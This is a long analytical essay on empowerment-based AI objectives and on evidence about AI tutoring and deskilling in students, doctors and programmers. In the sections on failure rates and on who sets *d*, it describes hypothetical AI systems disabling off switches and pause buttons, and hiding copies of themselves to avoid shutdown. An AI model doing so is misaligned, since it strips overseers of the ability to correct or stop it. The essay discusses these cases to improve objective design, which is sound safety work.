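Any positive *d* makes closing the app worse than doing nothing. But teaching beats improving the AI only if *d* is above 0.5, so the AI would have to expect to be unavailable more than half the time. At a *d* of 0.1, teaching wins only if the same effort adds more than nine times as many bits. (This single step ignores how long a lesson lasts, which can change the answer a good deal.)

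A small *d* also gives the app little protection. At *d* = 0.01, closing the app loses 0.02 bits, so the AI would close it if the extra data raised total power by 0.03 bits.

The answer also depends on averaging plain bits. With Heitzig and Potham's exponential reward, teaching wins once *d* passes the same limit as *γp* in the pause-button calculation, 1/(2^(*y*−*x*) + 1). That is about 11% for an uplift of 3 bits and about 0.1% for 10 bits. The limit is lower for larger uplifts, which makes sense because people who depend heavily on an AI lose most when it fails. A designer who averages plain bits misses this, because an extra bit of independent power then counts the same for someone who has 1 bit without the AI as for someone who has 50.

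A designer could instead let the AI maximise total power and penalise it for reducing independent power. The assistant would then improve itself and leave the app alone unless closing it brought a large enough gain, but it would have no reason to teach. Krakovna and colleagues' results suggest some caution about penalising only reductions. In one of their simulations, the AI could disable an off switch. When the penalty was measured against what would have happened if the AI had done nothing from the start, the AI disabled the switch if the penalty covered only losses of reachable states or attainable rewards, but not if it covered gains as well. However, a penalty on every change in a person's independent power would also discourage the AI from teaching her.

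### An assumed rate of failure

Heitzig and Potham suggest a many-step version of the mixture in an appendix to their 2026 paper. They wrap the robot's world model in a second model, which adds a rate *δ* at which the robot becomes defunct, either temporarily or permanently. A defunct robot does nothing. The robot plans as if this might happen, so it should avoid policies that make people depend on it too much.

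They require *δ* to be greater than 1 − *γ*, where *γ* is the robot's discount factor. A short calculation shows why that is a sensible limit. If failure is permanent, the share of the robot's discounted future in which it is defunct is

$$w=\frac{\gamma\delta}{1-\gamma+\gamma\delta}$$

With *γ* at 0.99 and *δ* at 0.01, *w* is 0.497, so at Heitzig and Potham's limit the future without the robot weighs almost exactly as much as the future with it. If the robot averaged plain bits, it would start to prefer teaching to self-improvement at the point of equal weight. With their exponential reward, it would prefer teaching at this rate for practically any uplift, provided that a bit of either kind took the same effort.

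This keeps independent power in the score more reliably than a pause button does, because a robot can disable a pause button but has no action that removes the assumed failure from its model. The assumption also reduces the loss the robot calculates from destruction, by about half at these settings, since its model already has it failing soon.

The failure rate also has drawbacks. If one step is a day, a *δ* of 0.01 makes the robot plan as if it will last a hundred days on average and has less than a 3% chance of still running in a year. It would repair a roof in sections and leave it watertight every evening, which is an improvement. But it would also be reluctant to start a two-year project to convert a house for a wheelchair user if the work was useless until the end. If one step is a second, the same *δ* makes the robot plan as if it will last less than two minutes on average.

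A defunct robot that does nothing matches the "off now" baseline, so it has the same problem as the winding road example. What happens when the robot stops depends on what it was holding at the time. This is partly useful because it gives the robot a reason to avoid positions where stopping is dangerous. The failure rate doesn't cover a robot that stays on and does the wrong thing. In their conclusion, Heitzig and Potham mention assuming a robot that acts at random, which is closer to a malfunction.

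### A robot that turns against people

In their other hedge, the designer adds to the model a flag that marks the robot as corrupted, and a small rate at which the flag switches on permanently. While it is on, the model reverses the sign of human power, so the robot expects its corrupted self to make people as powerless as it can. When the uncorrupted robot looks ahead to such a future, it reverses the sign of the long-term score again, so that harm to people counts as harm.

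The two hedges guard against different risks, failure and corruption. In the example with the boxes of switches, the robot kept thirty switches whose labels the person could not read. Those switches do her no harm if the robot merely stops working, so the failure rate gives it no reason to give them up. But a corrupted robot could use all thirty against her. A robot that allows for corruption therefore has a reason to hold fewer switches, and to leave her a way of stopping it that still works after it has turned hostile.

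Taken literally, though, the formula does not seem to do this reliably. The long-term score is a logarithm of a sum over future steps, so it depends on the length of the future as well as on human power. Suppose a person has a constant *b* bits of power over a long future and *γ* is 0.99. The normal score is then *b* − 6.6, where 6.6 is the base-2 logarithm of 100. The corrupted robot's score is −*b* − 6.6. Reversing the sign gives *b* + 6.6, so the corrupted future looks 13.3 bits better than a normal future in which the person has the same power.

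For the woman with 6 bits, the robot would therefore count its corruption as an improvement even if its corrupted self took all 6. In the model it cannot choose to become corrupted, but it would make little effort to limit the damage. Dividing the sum by 100, so that the weights on future steps add up to 1, would remove the error when power is constant. When power varies, there would still be a problem, because the normal score gives most weight to the periods when people have least power, while reversing the sign twice gives most weight to the periods when they have most. It would be safer for the uncorrupted robot to predict what its corrupted self would do and then apply the normal score to the result.

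Neither of Heitzig and Potham's papers reports an experiment with the failure rate or the corruption flag. The five training runs in their 2025 paper included neither, and the 2026 paper leaves empirical validation to a companion paper. *Corrigibility Transformation* tests a different method of making AI systems accept shutdown. It replaces the usual training signal with one based on how well each action would have served the original goal if the AI had rejected any update. In navigation puzzles and in language models that write code, the trained systems accepted shutdown and changes to their goals, and still performed well when nobody changed anything. But an assistant that accepts being switched off can still leave its user with 1 bit afterwards.

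### Who sets the failure probability

One answer is that *d* should be a forecast of the share of time the person will be without the AI. For a service that works 99.9% of the time, *d* would be 0.001, and teaching would have to add 999 times as many bits per hour of effort to be worthwhile. That value of *d* seems too low for most people, partly because outages are not the main risk. If a woman expects to live for forty more years and a developer withdraws her assistant after thirty, with no replacement, she is without it for a quarter of that time.

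The other answer is that *d* expresses how much independence matters, regardless of the real failure rate. A designer might set it at 0.2 even for an assistant that never fails, because the risk of a breakdown is not the only reason for people to be able to manage alone. On this view *d* is not a probability, so the AI should not revise it when it learns more about its own reliability.

Letting the AI revise *d* causes trouble even if *d* is meant as a forecast. The score subtracts *d* times the uplift, *y* − *x*, so an AI can raise its score by making itself less likely to stop. With an uplift of 10 bits, lowering *d* from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the score by 0.9 bits. The AI could do this honestly by fixing its bugs, or it could hide copies of itself where nobody can shut them down. Heitzig and Potham's wrapper avoids the problem by adding the same rate whatever the robot does.

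Experience also misleads an AI about how likely it is to fail. Suppose it estimates its daily chance of failure with Laplace's rule, a standard method for events that may not have happened yet, which adds one to the number of failures and divides by the number of days plus two. After ten years without a failure, its estimate is about 0.03%. With *γ* at 0.99, the weight on independent power falls to about 2.6%. For the ten-year user, whose uplift is 4 bits, even the exponential reward favours teaching only when that weight is above about 6%. So the AI would stop protecting her independence after a long period of smooth service, which is also what leads people to rely on it.

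An AI's own records are also biased, because any AI that can still consult them has never failed permanently. Corruption is even harder to estimate, since a corrupted AI may report, sincerely or not, that it is working well. Better estimates would have to come from people who can observe many similar systems and count those that failed or that a developer withdrew.

The developer has these records, but it also benefits from a low *d*, because customers find it harder to leave an assistant that has taught them nothing. The user has better reasons to choose well, and she knows things that the developer doesn't, such as whether her daughter could take over her finances. But she may underestimate the risk or not want lessons. An outside body could set a minimum, and users could choose a higher value if they wish. The value should also differ between tasks. The man with the artificial knee might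 choose a low *d* for walking, so that nobody makes him practise on crutches, and a high one for the medicines that his assistant orders every month.

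## Teaching a skill or doing the task

Heitzig and Potham expect that an AI that maximises human power will teach people useful skills. They call this "our intuition" and offer no proof or experiment. A small calculation suggests that the expectation holds for some skills and some AIs, and that a reliable AI has the least reason to teach.

### When a lesson pays for itself

Suppose the woman's assistant can spend five days teaching her to file her taxes and move her savings herself. Teaching takes time away from one of her chores, so she has 5 bits of power instead of 6 on each of those days. As long as the assistant works, the lessons don't add to her power, because it would do both jobs anyway. But if the assistant permanently fails, she has 5 bits from then on instead of 3.

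With a discount factor of 0.99 per day, the cost is 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + 0.99³ + 0.99⁴, or about 4.9. For the benefit, let *δ* be the chance that the assistant fails on any given day. The expected discounted time after the failure is

$$\frac{1}{1-0.99}-\frac{1}{1-0.99(1-\delta)}$$

The first term, 100, is the discounted length of the whole future. The second is the discounted length of the period in which the assistant still works. The lesson adds 2 bits for each unit of difference between them.

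| Daily chance of failure | Value of the lesson | Value minus cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99.5 | 94.6 |
| 0.001 | 18.0 | 13.1 |
| 0.00025 | 4.8 | −0.1 |
| 0.0001 | 2.0 | −2.9 |

The lesson is worthwhile if *δ* is above about 0.00025, or one failure in eleven years. So a more reliable assistant teaches her less. At 0.01, the minimum rate in Heitzig and Potham's failure hedge, the gain from the lesson is about twenty times the loss.

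The limit depends heavily on the assistant's patience. Raising the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.999 lowers the limit a hundredfold, to one failure in about 1,100 years. So a patient assistant would teach her even if it were extremely reliable, at least if she lived forever and never forgot the lesson.

In reality, she would forget some of the lesson, because she gets no practice while the assistant does her taxes. If the lesson's value fades by 1% a day until the assistant fails, the limit doubles to about 0.0005. The model also assumes that the lesson works and that no rival assistant replaces the one that failed.

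It also averages plain bits. Under Heitzig and Potham's exponential reward, a bit is worth more to her when she has 3 than when she has 6, so the limit is about 0.00008. If the assistant raised her from 3 bits to 13, the limit would be below one in a million.

The most important simplification is that the assistant has no better use for its time. If it could spend the same five days on an improvement to itself worth 2 more bits, *δ* would again have to be about 0.01 for an assistant that averages plain bits to prefer the lesson. It could do both, one after the other, but if it always has another improvement to make, it may never get to the lesson.

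### Skills that make her orders better

Some lessons are worthwhile even if the assistant never fails, because they help a person use it. A person who picks the intended item from a menu of sixty-four only 24% of the time has 1.9 bits by Heitzig and Potham's measure. A lesson that raised her accuracy to 70% would give her 5 bits on every day that the assistant works.

After a five-day lesson, the discounted length of the remaining future is about 95 days. A gain of just over 0.05 bits a day is enough to make up for what is lost during the lesson. In this example, that means raising her accuracy from 24.2% to 24.6%.

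The assistant could instead shorten the menu. The best length for this person under Heitzig and Potham's formula is about nineteen items, which would give her 2.4 bits. Shortening the menu takes almost no effort but gains much less than the lesson would. An AI that maximised channel capacity would neither shorten the menu nor give the lesson.

Knowledge that helps a user give an AI assistant better instructions may also be useful without the assistant. If she learns which expenses are tax-deductible, she can ask for a better tax return, notice a bad one, and do a fair job of filling in the form herself. But she might instead learn which phrases work best with the assistant, which is useless once the assistant is gone. An AI that maximises total human power has no reason to prefer teaching her about taxes to teaching her those phrases.

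### Answers and hints in a mathematics class

Whether people learn from an assistant depends partly on the kind of help it gives. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) compared two mathematics tutors built on OpenAI's GPT-4 in a study of nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023.

Each class had four 90-minute sessions. A teacher reviewed a topic, the students practised on set problems, and then they took an exam with no books or laptops. Each exam problem closely resembled a practice problem. During practice, some classes had only their notes and textbook. Others had "GPT Base", which worked much like ordinary ChatGPT and usually gave the solution when asked. The rest had "GPT Tutor", which had instructions to give hints but never the full solution.

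The table gives average marks out of 100, calculated from the control group's average and the estimated effect of each tutor.

| | Practice, with the tool | Exam, without it |
|---|---|---|
| Notes and textbook only | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| GPT Base | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

GPT Base raised practice marks by 48% and lowered exam marks by 17%. GPT Tutor raised practice marks by 127% and made no detectable difference to exam marks. GPT Tutor's hints prevented the drop in exam marks, but students who had them learned no more than students with a textbook.

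The gap between a tutor's two columns is a rough measure of uplift. The gap is 33 points for GPT Tutor and 15 for GPT Base, but GPT Base was the one that did harm. A large uplift is therefore not evidence of lost skill. Detecting lost skill requires comparing the exam column with the exam marks of students who had no AI.

Bastani and colleagues think that students used GPT Base as a "crutch". Their most common message was a request for the answer. When the researchers made the same request, GPT Base was right only 51% of the time, so it might also have harmed students by teaching them wrong methods. But its logical errors lowered practice marks without detectably affecting marks on the matching exam problems, which suggests that students copied the answers without taking in the reasoning.

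This explanation is plausible but not certain. In the analysis that separates out the tutor's errors, the estimated harm on problems that GPT Base always got right is 3.5 points, which is not statistically significant by itself. Apart from how readily the two tutors gave answers, they also differed in that GPT Tutor had the correct solution and a teacher's list of common mistakes for every problem, which probably accounts for part of its advantage during practice.

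### Robots that withdraw their help

Rehabilitation engineers met the same problem with robots that help people move after a stroke. A robot that moves a patient's arm along the right path produces a good movement whether or not the patient tries. An assist-as-needed robot gives only as much help as the patient needs to complete the movement. One simple rule sets the force for the next movement from the last one:

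$$F_{n+1}=f\,F_n+g\,e_n$$

Here *F* is the robot's force, *e* is how far the patient fell short, *g* sets how strongly the robot responds to that error, and *f* is a forgetting factor. If *f* is 1, the robot keeps pushing just as hard after the patient stops making errors, so the training never shows whether they still need the help. If *f* is 0.8, the force falls by a fifth after each movement without an error, and after ten such movements it is about a tenth of what it was. If the patient falls short again, the robot pushes harder.

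*Optimizing Compliant, Model-Based Robotic Assistance to Promote Neurorehabilitation* (Wolbrecht, Chan and colleagues, 2008) tested a more elaborate version of this idea on stroke patients. The forgetting term reduced what the researchers call slacking, in which patients cut their own effort and let the robot do the work.

That experiment measured effort, but a trial by Hornby and colleagues (2008) comes closer to measuring recovery. In it, 48 people who could walk but had long-term effects of a stroke did twelve half-hour sessions of walking practice. A robot guided the legs of half of them through a regular, symmetrical step, while a therapist helped the others by hand, only as much as necessary. The therapist's group gained more walking speed. But a therapist differs from a robot in many ways, so the trial doesn't prove that the amount of help made the difference.

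The forgetting factor regularly tests what the person can manage alone, which the woman's assistant had no reason to do. It withdraws a little help at a time, so the test doesn't require anyone to fall. This suits therapy, where the patient has come to recover, but the man with the powered knee from the earlier example would not want software that gradually stopped supporting him.

### Later trials of AI tutors

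Other trials suggest that AI help can teach people something. Pardos and Bhandari (2024), in *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, gave 274 people mathematics problems with hints from ChatGPT, hints from human tutors, or no hints. Only the group with ChatGPT's hints learned significantly more than the group without any. The two hint groups did not differ significantly, so the result doesn't show that ChatGPT's hints were better.

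*Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of these trials, which tested a tutor in ordinary classes with more than 6,000 middle-school students in and around Chattanooga, Tennessee. All of them used a platform with short videos, exercises and worked solutions. A random half also had an AI tutor that avoided giving direct answers. In a separate random split, half the students had to follow a "mastery rule" and get three questions right in a row before moving on. The researchers hoped this rule would give students a reason to understand the tutor's help, since copying one answer would not get them through the next question.

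The mastery rule raised the share of students who got three answers right in a row by 28.7 percentage points. On its own, the rule produced no clear gain on a test a week later. Students with the AI tutor worked more slowly and attempted fewer questions, but needed fewer attempts to recover from a mistake.

A week later, students who had both the tutor and the mastery rule scored about three percentage points higher on the first type of exercise they had practised than students who had only the rule. That difference is about as large as the effect of practising at all, but it is only marginally significant. The tutor made essentially no difference on the matching exercise from a topic they had not practised. The results from Oreopoulos and colleagues suggest that a little of the tutor's benefit lasted a week, which Bastani and colleagues could not check because they tested students in the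 same session.

*Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, by Chung, Zhang and colleagues, describes an experiment in a five-month Python course in Taipei. All the students had the same chatbot, which avoided giving answers to those who had not made a real effort. Half the students worked through a fixed sequence of problems from easy to hard. For the others, an algorithm chose the difficulty of the next problem by estimating how well each student had mastered the topic, based on the quality of their conversations with the chatbot and the number of serious attempts they made.

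The adaptive group scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on a written exam without AI. Chung and colleagues say that some estimates equate this to six to nine months of schooling, although Chung has called the conversion "not a perfect estimate", according to the Star-Telegram. The analysis covers 770 of the 1,047 students who took part and excludes those who dropped out. The Hechinger Report adds that the students were volunteers, and that beginners gained more than students who already knew some Python.

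Both groups had the chatbot, so the trial cannot show whether students would have learned less without it. It does suggest that a tutor can teach more by keeping an estimate of what the student understands. To raise independent power deliberately, an AI would need a similar estimate.

### An assistant trained to empower programmers

These tutors are all designed to teach. Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, started instead from empowerment and trained language models that suggest code while a programmer types. They believe this is the first use of an empowerment objective to train language-model agents. They object that existing assistants often write a long block of code, part of which solves the wrong problem, and leave the programmer to find and repair that part.

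Their method, called Empower, teaches an assistant when to stop. It works on a collection of finished programs:

1. Cut a program at a random point.
2. Use a language model to calculate how probable the next stretch of the real program is, given the text before the cut.
3. Keep the longest stretch whose probability stays above a threshold.
4. Train the assistant to write that stretch and then stop.

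In symbols, the stretch has *i*\* tokens, which are the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes:

$$i^*=\max\{\,i : -\log_2 \hat\pi(\text{next } i \text{ tokens}\mid \text{text so far})<\eta\,\}$$

Here *π̂* is the language model's probability, and *η* sets the threshold at 2 to the power −*η*. In the simulations, *η* was 0.32, which puts the threshold at about 80%. If the model gives each token a probability of 95%, four tokens together have a probability of 81% and five have 77%, so the assistant writes four and then hands over to the programmer.

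Predictability matters for empowerment because a person's next token cannot contain more information about the finished program than there is uncertainty about the token. If the language model can predict what someone will type, typing it gives them little control. Empower therefore has the assistant write the predictable parts and leave the rest to the person. But a token can be hard to predict and still matter little, as when a programmer names a variable, so the assistant will also stop at some choices that aren't worth anyone's attention.

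In tests on competitive programming problems, another language model simulated the programmer. It succeeded more than twice as often with the version of Empower built on Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, as with the best alternative. Ellis and colleagues then recruited eighteen people. Each worked on a Python problem alone for 25 minutes, and then for 15 minutes with each of two assistants, without knowing which was which. Fourteen preferred Empower to an untrained model that could suggest at most twenty tokens at a time. Participants accepted 8.1% of Empower's suggestions and 6.2% of the other model's, and tended to delete less of what they had accepted from Empower.

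The assistant that people used in this study could suggest much less probable stretches than the one the simulated programmer used. After a pilot, Ellis and colleagues set *η* to 4, which lets the assistant continue as long as the whole stretch has a probability above about 6%. A stretch with a probability that low is hard to call obvious. People may have liked the assistant mainly because it made fewer and shorter suggestions.

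The participants worked alone first and then with the assistant, and nobody tested them without it afterwards. The study therefore measures how well people work with the assistant and whether they like it. It provides no evidence about whether using the assistant made them more capable without it.

The method could easily reduce a beginner's independent power, because a language model may be able to predict the very code a student is trying to learn to write. Once a student has typed the first line of a standard sorting routine, a good model can probably predict the rest, so Empower would train the assistant to write it. A more capable model would also predict more of each program, leaving less for the programmer to write. An experienced programmer may well want this, but for a student the threshold would have to depend on what the student can already write, which is closer to what the Taipei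 algorithm estimates.

### Whether assistants teach when someone asks

*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tests whether general-purpose assistants will teach a person who wants to learn. It tested 25 language models on six kinds of behaviour that support people's control over their lives, one of which is encouraging learning. An AI wrote the 500 test messages for encouraging learning, most of which come from imaginary students who ask for guidance and specifically ask not to be told the answer.

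Another AI marks each reply out of ten. It takes off seven points if the reply gives the final answer, five if it gives a method that requires no thought from the student, and four if it asks no guiding questions. It takes off the same or less for other faults, such as leaving out necessary background.

In one test, a student asks why a measure of a statistical model's fit keeps falling as they add variables. Claude 3 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, only explained the reason and scored zero. A later Claude model asked what the measure might be penalising, suggested a small experiment with random data, and scored ten.

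The average score for encouraging learning was 33.5%. Claude 4.1 Opus did best with 62.0%, and the best OpenAI model, GPT-5, scored 42.9%. The models typically gave a detailed explanation and then stated the answer. They date from 2025 or earlier, and their developers have since released newer ones, so the scores are weak evidence of how assistants behave now.

The scores also call for caution because AI markers agreed less about this behaviour than about the others. Each test is a single message, so a model gets no credit for questions it would have asked after a short opening explanation. Nobody measured whether high-scoring replies teach real students anything.

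A low score is still a fair criticism of an assistant, whatever one thinks about teaching people who have not asked for it. The imaginary students said what kind of help they wanted, and the models often gave them another kind. In those cases, the models neither did what the students asked nor encouraged learning.

### Reasons not to learn

Many people don't want lessons. A nurse who gets home late and asks an AI to fill in her tax return may have no interest in tax law, and the AI would insult her by making her guess which box comes next. Sturgeon and colleagues accept that some users may reasonably prefer assistants that score lower on their benchmark.

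An economic argument supports her. Nearly everything a modern person can do depends on other people's skills. A baker who made his own shoes, set his own broken bones and wrote his own contracts would do all of these badly and bake less bread. By specialising, he can do far more than someone who is self-sufficient. Heitzig and Potham's measure reflects this, since they count money as a source of power partly because people can pay others to act for them. Calculators reduced the need for arithmetic and typing reduced the need for handwriting, as Bastani and colleagues acknowledge, and neither change is much to regret.

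Bastani and colleagues reply that ChatGPT replaces a much wider range of intellectual skills than a calculator does, and that it is often wrong. Improvements in models have made the errors less important and the wider range of skills more important.

The baker also differs from someone who relies on a single AI because his helpers seldom fail together. Suppose each of ten tasks adds one bit to a person's power, and any helper is unavailable 1% of the time. The person has the same average number of bits with ten separate helpers as with one AI that does everything. But under Heitzig and Potham's exponential reward, each lost bit doubles the penalty. Compared with a case where nothing ever fails, the expected penalty is about 10% higher with ten independent helpers and about eleven times as large with one AI, because all ten tasks stop when the AI is unavailable.

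This argument supports having several helpers at least as much as it supports lessons. The baker doesn't need to learn law in case he loses his lawyer, as long as there are other lawyers. But if everyone hands the same skill to the same AI, there may be nobody left to hire or learn from, so somebody should keep the skill, though it doesn't have to be the nurse.

A good compromise is for the AI to offer lessons and let people refuse them. Heitzig and Potham's measure could reward this without any assumption about failure. If the designer's list of goals includes people's own abilities, such as "she can file her own taxes", an assistant willing to teach her increases the number of goals she can attain, just as one willing to repair her roof does. The assistant is rewarded for being willing to teach, so it has no reason to press a lesson on someone who doesn't want one.

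Leaving the choice to the person works only if she knows what she is giving up. The students in Turkey who had used GPT Base did worse on the exam but did not think they had learned less, and those who had used GPT Tutor wrongly thought they had done better. A person who turns down lessons because she believes she could still manage alone may be just as wrong. If she agrees, an assistant could occasionally let her try a small task by herself and show her the result before she decides about lessons.

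## Whether using AI causes deskilling

Someone who turns down an assistant's lessons because she can already do the task assumes her skill will last. Only a test without the AI can show whether skills last while an AI does the work. Researchers have run such tests on doctors, programmers and customer-support agents, and the results conflict.

### Losing, missing and exchanging a skill

An experienced doctor who gets worse at reading X-rays after she starts using an AI has lost a skill. A trainee who has had the AI since her first day may never learn to read X-rays well without it. *AI-induced Deskilling in Medicine* (Natali, Marconi and colleagues, 2025) calls this upskilling inhibition. Another doctor may exchange one skill for another, getting worse at reading X-rays but better at spotting the AI's mistakes.

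Each case needs a different test. For the experienced doctor, researchers need only compare her unaided work before and after she started using the AI. The same comparison would make the trainee look like a success because she started with no skill, so researchers have to compare her with trainees who learned without the AI. For the third doctor, they have to test both skills.

People who use AI may often lose some skills and gain others. Crowston and Bolici (2025), in *Deskilling and upskilling with AI systems*, conclude from earlier studies that deskilling, or a levelling of ability, is a frequent result, but that users can also become skilled at writing prompts and at evaluating and editing what the AI produces. Not all of these new skills add to a person's independent power. Skill at prompting is useless when the AI is off, but someone who has learned to evaluate contracts drafted by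 an AI can also evaluate those drafted by a human lawyer.

*Becoming The Man Without Qualities?* (Cantarella, Molinari and Strozzi, 2026) uses American data from 2011 to 2025 to study how AI changes the abilities, skills and knowledge that jobs require. Such data cannot settle whether using AI causes deskilling, because an employer may stop requiring a skill that people still have, or keep requiring one that they are losing.

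### From the objective to a lost skill

The argument that an empowerment objective leads to deskilling runs as follows:

1. The AI maximises a person's total power.
2. When both of them could do a task, the AI does it if that is quicker or more reliable.
3. The person then gets less practice.
4. Without practice, her skill fades or never forms.
5. Her total power does not register the loss, because the AI still does the task.

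The first step is the designer's choice, and the second follows from it if the person is willing to hand the task over. The third and fourth are empirical. The fifth follows from the definition of total power. The woman in the example still has 6 bits with her assistant even if she forgets how to set her own heating.

The fifth step fails for skills a person needs to direct or check the AI, because losing them also lowers her total power. But as the AI improves, it makes fewer mistakes for her to catch, so losing these skills affects its score less.

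There is some evidence for the third step. *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026) interviewed junior software developers, and 12 of the 13 accounts suggest that the developers no longer ask senior colleagues about syntax or which library to use, because AI answers those questions. They still ask about business rules and the overall design of the software. Most thought that they learned less deeply with AI than by reading and trial and error. These are self-reports, and nobody tested the developers without the AI.

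On the fourth step, Ferdman (2025), in *AI deskilling is a structural problem*, recalls a point Lisanne Bainbridge made about automation in 1983. People retrieve knowledge efficiently only if they use it often. A machine that handles routine cases and leaves the exceptions to its operator therefore gives her the hardest work and removes the practice that would have prepared her for it. But skills fade at very different rates, and few people forget one like swimming.

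### Endoscopists with and without AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for polyps, growths that can turn into cancer. Some clinics use an AI that draws a box on the video around anything that looks like a polyp. One common measure of a doctor's skill is the share of examinations in which she finds at least one adenoma, a type of polyp. Higher detection rates mean fewer later cancers and deaths.

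Budzyń and colleagues (*The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, 2025) studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, they compared only examinations done without AI, from the three months before the centres introduced it and the three months after. The doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

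A drop of six percentage points amounts to sixty patients in every thousand examinations. If a doctor's chance of finding whatever she looked for fell by the same proportion, a fifth, she would lose about 0.7 bits of independent power by Heitzig and Potham's measure, but no total power as long as the AI found what she missed.

The main criticism of the study is that the researchers did not randomly assign doctors or examinations. The patients may have differed between the two periods, or detection may vary with the season. The fall in detection remained after a statistical adjustment for other factors (odds ratio 0.69, 0.53 to 0.89), but an adjustment corrects only for what the researchers recorded. The interval for the raw fall also matches a calculation that treats every examination as independent, although 19 doctors did them all, so the true uncertainty may be larger.

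*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) covers 5,013 examinations by thirteen Norwegian endoscopists, who worked first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The table gives the share of examinations in which they found a polyp at least 5 millimetres wide.

| | Before | With AI | After |
|---|---|---|---|
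| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it, but afterwards neither group was detectably better or worse than at the start. The inexperienced doctors' 36.3% mostly reflects a change in who did the examinations rather than lasting improvement. The three who had found the most polyps at the start did 41% of the group's examinations in the first phase and 71% in the last. In a model that allows for differences between doctors, the odds ratio is 1.03, with an interval from 0.79 to 1.34.

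The trial could easily have missed a moderate loss. For the experienced doctors, the odds ratio between the first and last phases is 0.93, with an interval from 0.76 to 1.12. At the lower end of that interval, the rate would have fallen from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large a fall as the one in Poland. Three of the inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. Critics could also object that the trial ignored small polyps, which might be the first polyps that doctors used to the AI would miss. Pedersen and colleagues answer that larger polyps matter more to patients.

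They suggest that both studies may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when they did the examinations included in the results, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. For the experienced Norwegians, the average examination in the last phase came about four months after the average one with AI, so a loss that lasted a few weeks would hardly show in the results. As with the "off now" baseline, the answer depends on how long the person has had to adjust.

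Another possibility is that the experienced Norwegians never relied on the AI. It did not raise their detection rate, and some doctors found its sound signal disturbing. If the experienced Norwegians kept searching for polyps as carefully as before, they had no loss of skill to recover from. Other doctors may search less when the AI is on. Pedersen and colleagues cite an eye-tracking study by Troya and colleagues in which doctors' gaze travelled a shorter distance with AI.

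Two further studies of endoscopists found no harm. Okumura and colleagues saw no decline in unaided detection after a clinic introduced AI, but their study lasted three years, long enough that the endoscopists' growing experience could have hidden a loss of skill. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who trained with AI did better in their later independent work. The study followed only six endoscopists, so one unusually good trainee could make a large difference to the result.

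### Programmers learning a new library

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested people on a skill they did not yet have. The 52 participants, mostly junior software engineers, used the programming language Python every week but did not know Trio, a library of ready-made code for programs that handle several jobs at once. They had 35 minutes to build two features with Trio, and a randomly chosen half had an AI assistant that could write the correct code on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

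The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the others 67%, a difference that chance would rarely produce (p = 0.01). The gap is 17 percentage points, or about a quarter of the other group's score, though Anthropic, which presents the trial as its own research, calls it "17% lower". It was widest on debugging, the skill a programmer needs to catch an AI's mistakes. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

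Screen recordings revealed six ways of using the assistant.

| What people did | People | Minutes | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the AI write everything | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had the AI find and fix their errors | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Had the AI write code, then asked about it | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 | 68% |
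| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65% |

The twelve people in the last three rows averaged about 69%, slightly more than the group without AI, and the twelve in the first three rows averaged about 33%. Asking for explanations may protect learning, but people chose how to use the assistant, and those who asked about concepts might have learned the most anyway. Anthropic does not claim that the way people used the AI caused the difference.

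The software engineer Goedecke, in *How does AI impact skill formation?*, accepts that people learn less when they give a problem to an AI, but he criticizes the trial. Half of the AI group spent most of their time retyping the AI's code by hand. Without them, AI users were 25% faster. He also wonders why the trial used GPT-4o, an old model even then. Both criticisms weaken the finding about speed more than the one about learning. The retypers scored as badly as the people who copied and pasted, so typing out a solution apparently didn't help them learn. A better model might explain Trio more clearly, but its users would also have fewer errors to work through, and Anthropic suspects that the group without AI learned to debug by working through errors. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) reports that coding agents, a newer kind of tool, improve productivity but harm understanding.

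Goedecke's most interesting objection is that people who learn less from each task may still learn more overall if they do more tasks. He imagines a programmer who learns 75% as much per task with AI. The AI group's quiz scores were almost exactly 75% of the other group's, so the AI group would have to do a third more tasks to learn as much. At the speeds in the trial, they would do only about 9% more. Those who had the AI write everything would need to do 72% more tasks but would do only 28% more.

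These figures treat quiz scores as amounts of learning that can be added together, which favors the AI. Someone who had learned nothing about Trio would probably still get a few questions right, so the AI group may well have learned less than 75% as much as the others.

The trial's most important limit is its short duration. Participants took the quiz minutes after the task, and Anthropic says the result does not settle whether such scores predict long-term skill.

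### Customer support when the software fails

The best evidence that people can learn from an AI while it helps them comes from a large American business-software company. In late 2020 and early 2021, the company gave many of its customer-support agents, most of them in the Philippines, an AI that suggested replies during text chats. Its developer had trained it on past conversations, labeling the ones handled by the best agents. Agents could send a suggestion, edit it or ignore it.

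Economists compared the records of 5,172 customer-support agents with and without an AI assistant. New agents gained the most, and after two months with the AI they performed as well as agents who had worked for more than six months without it. They may have learned the job, or they may only have been passing on the AI's answers.

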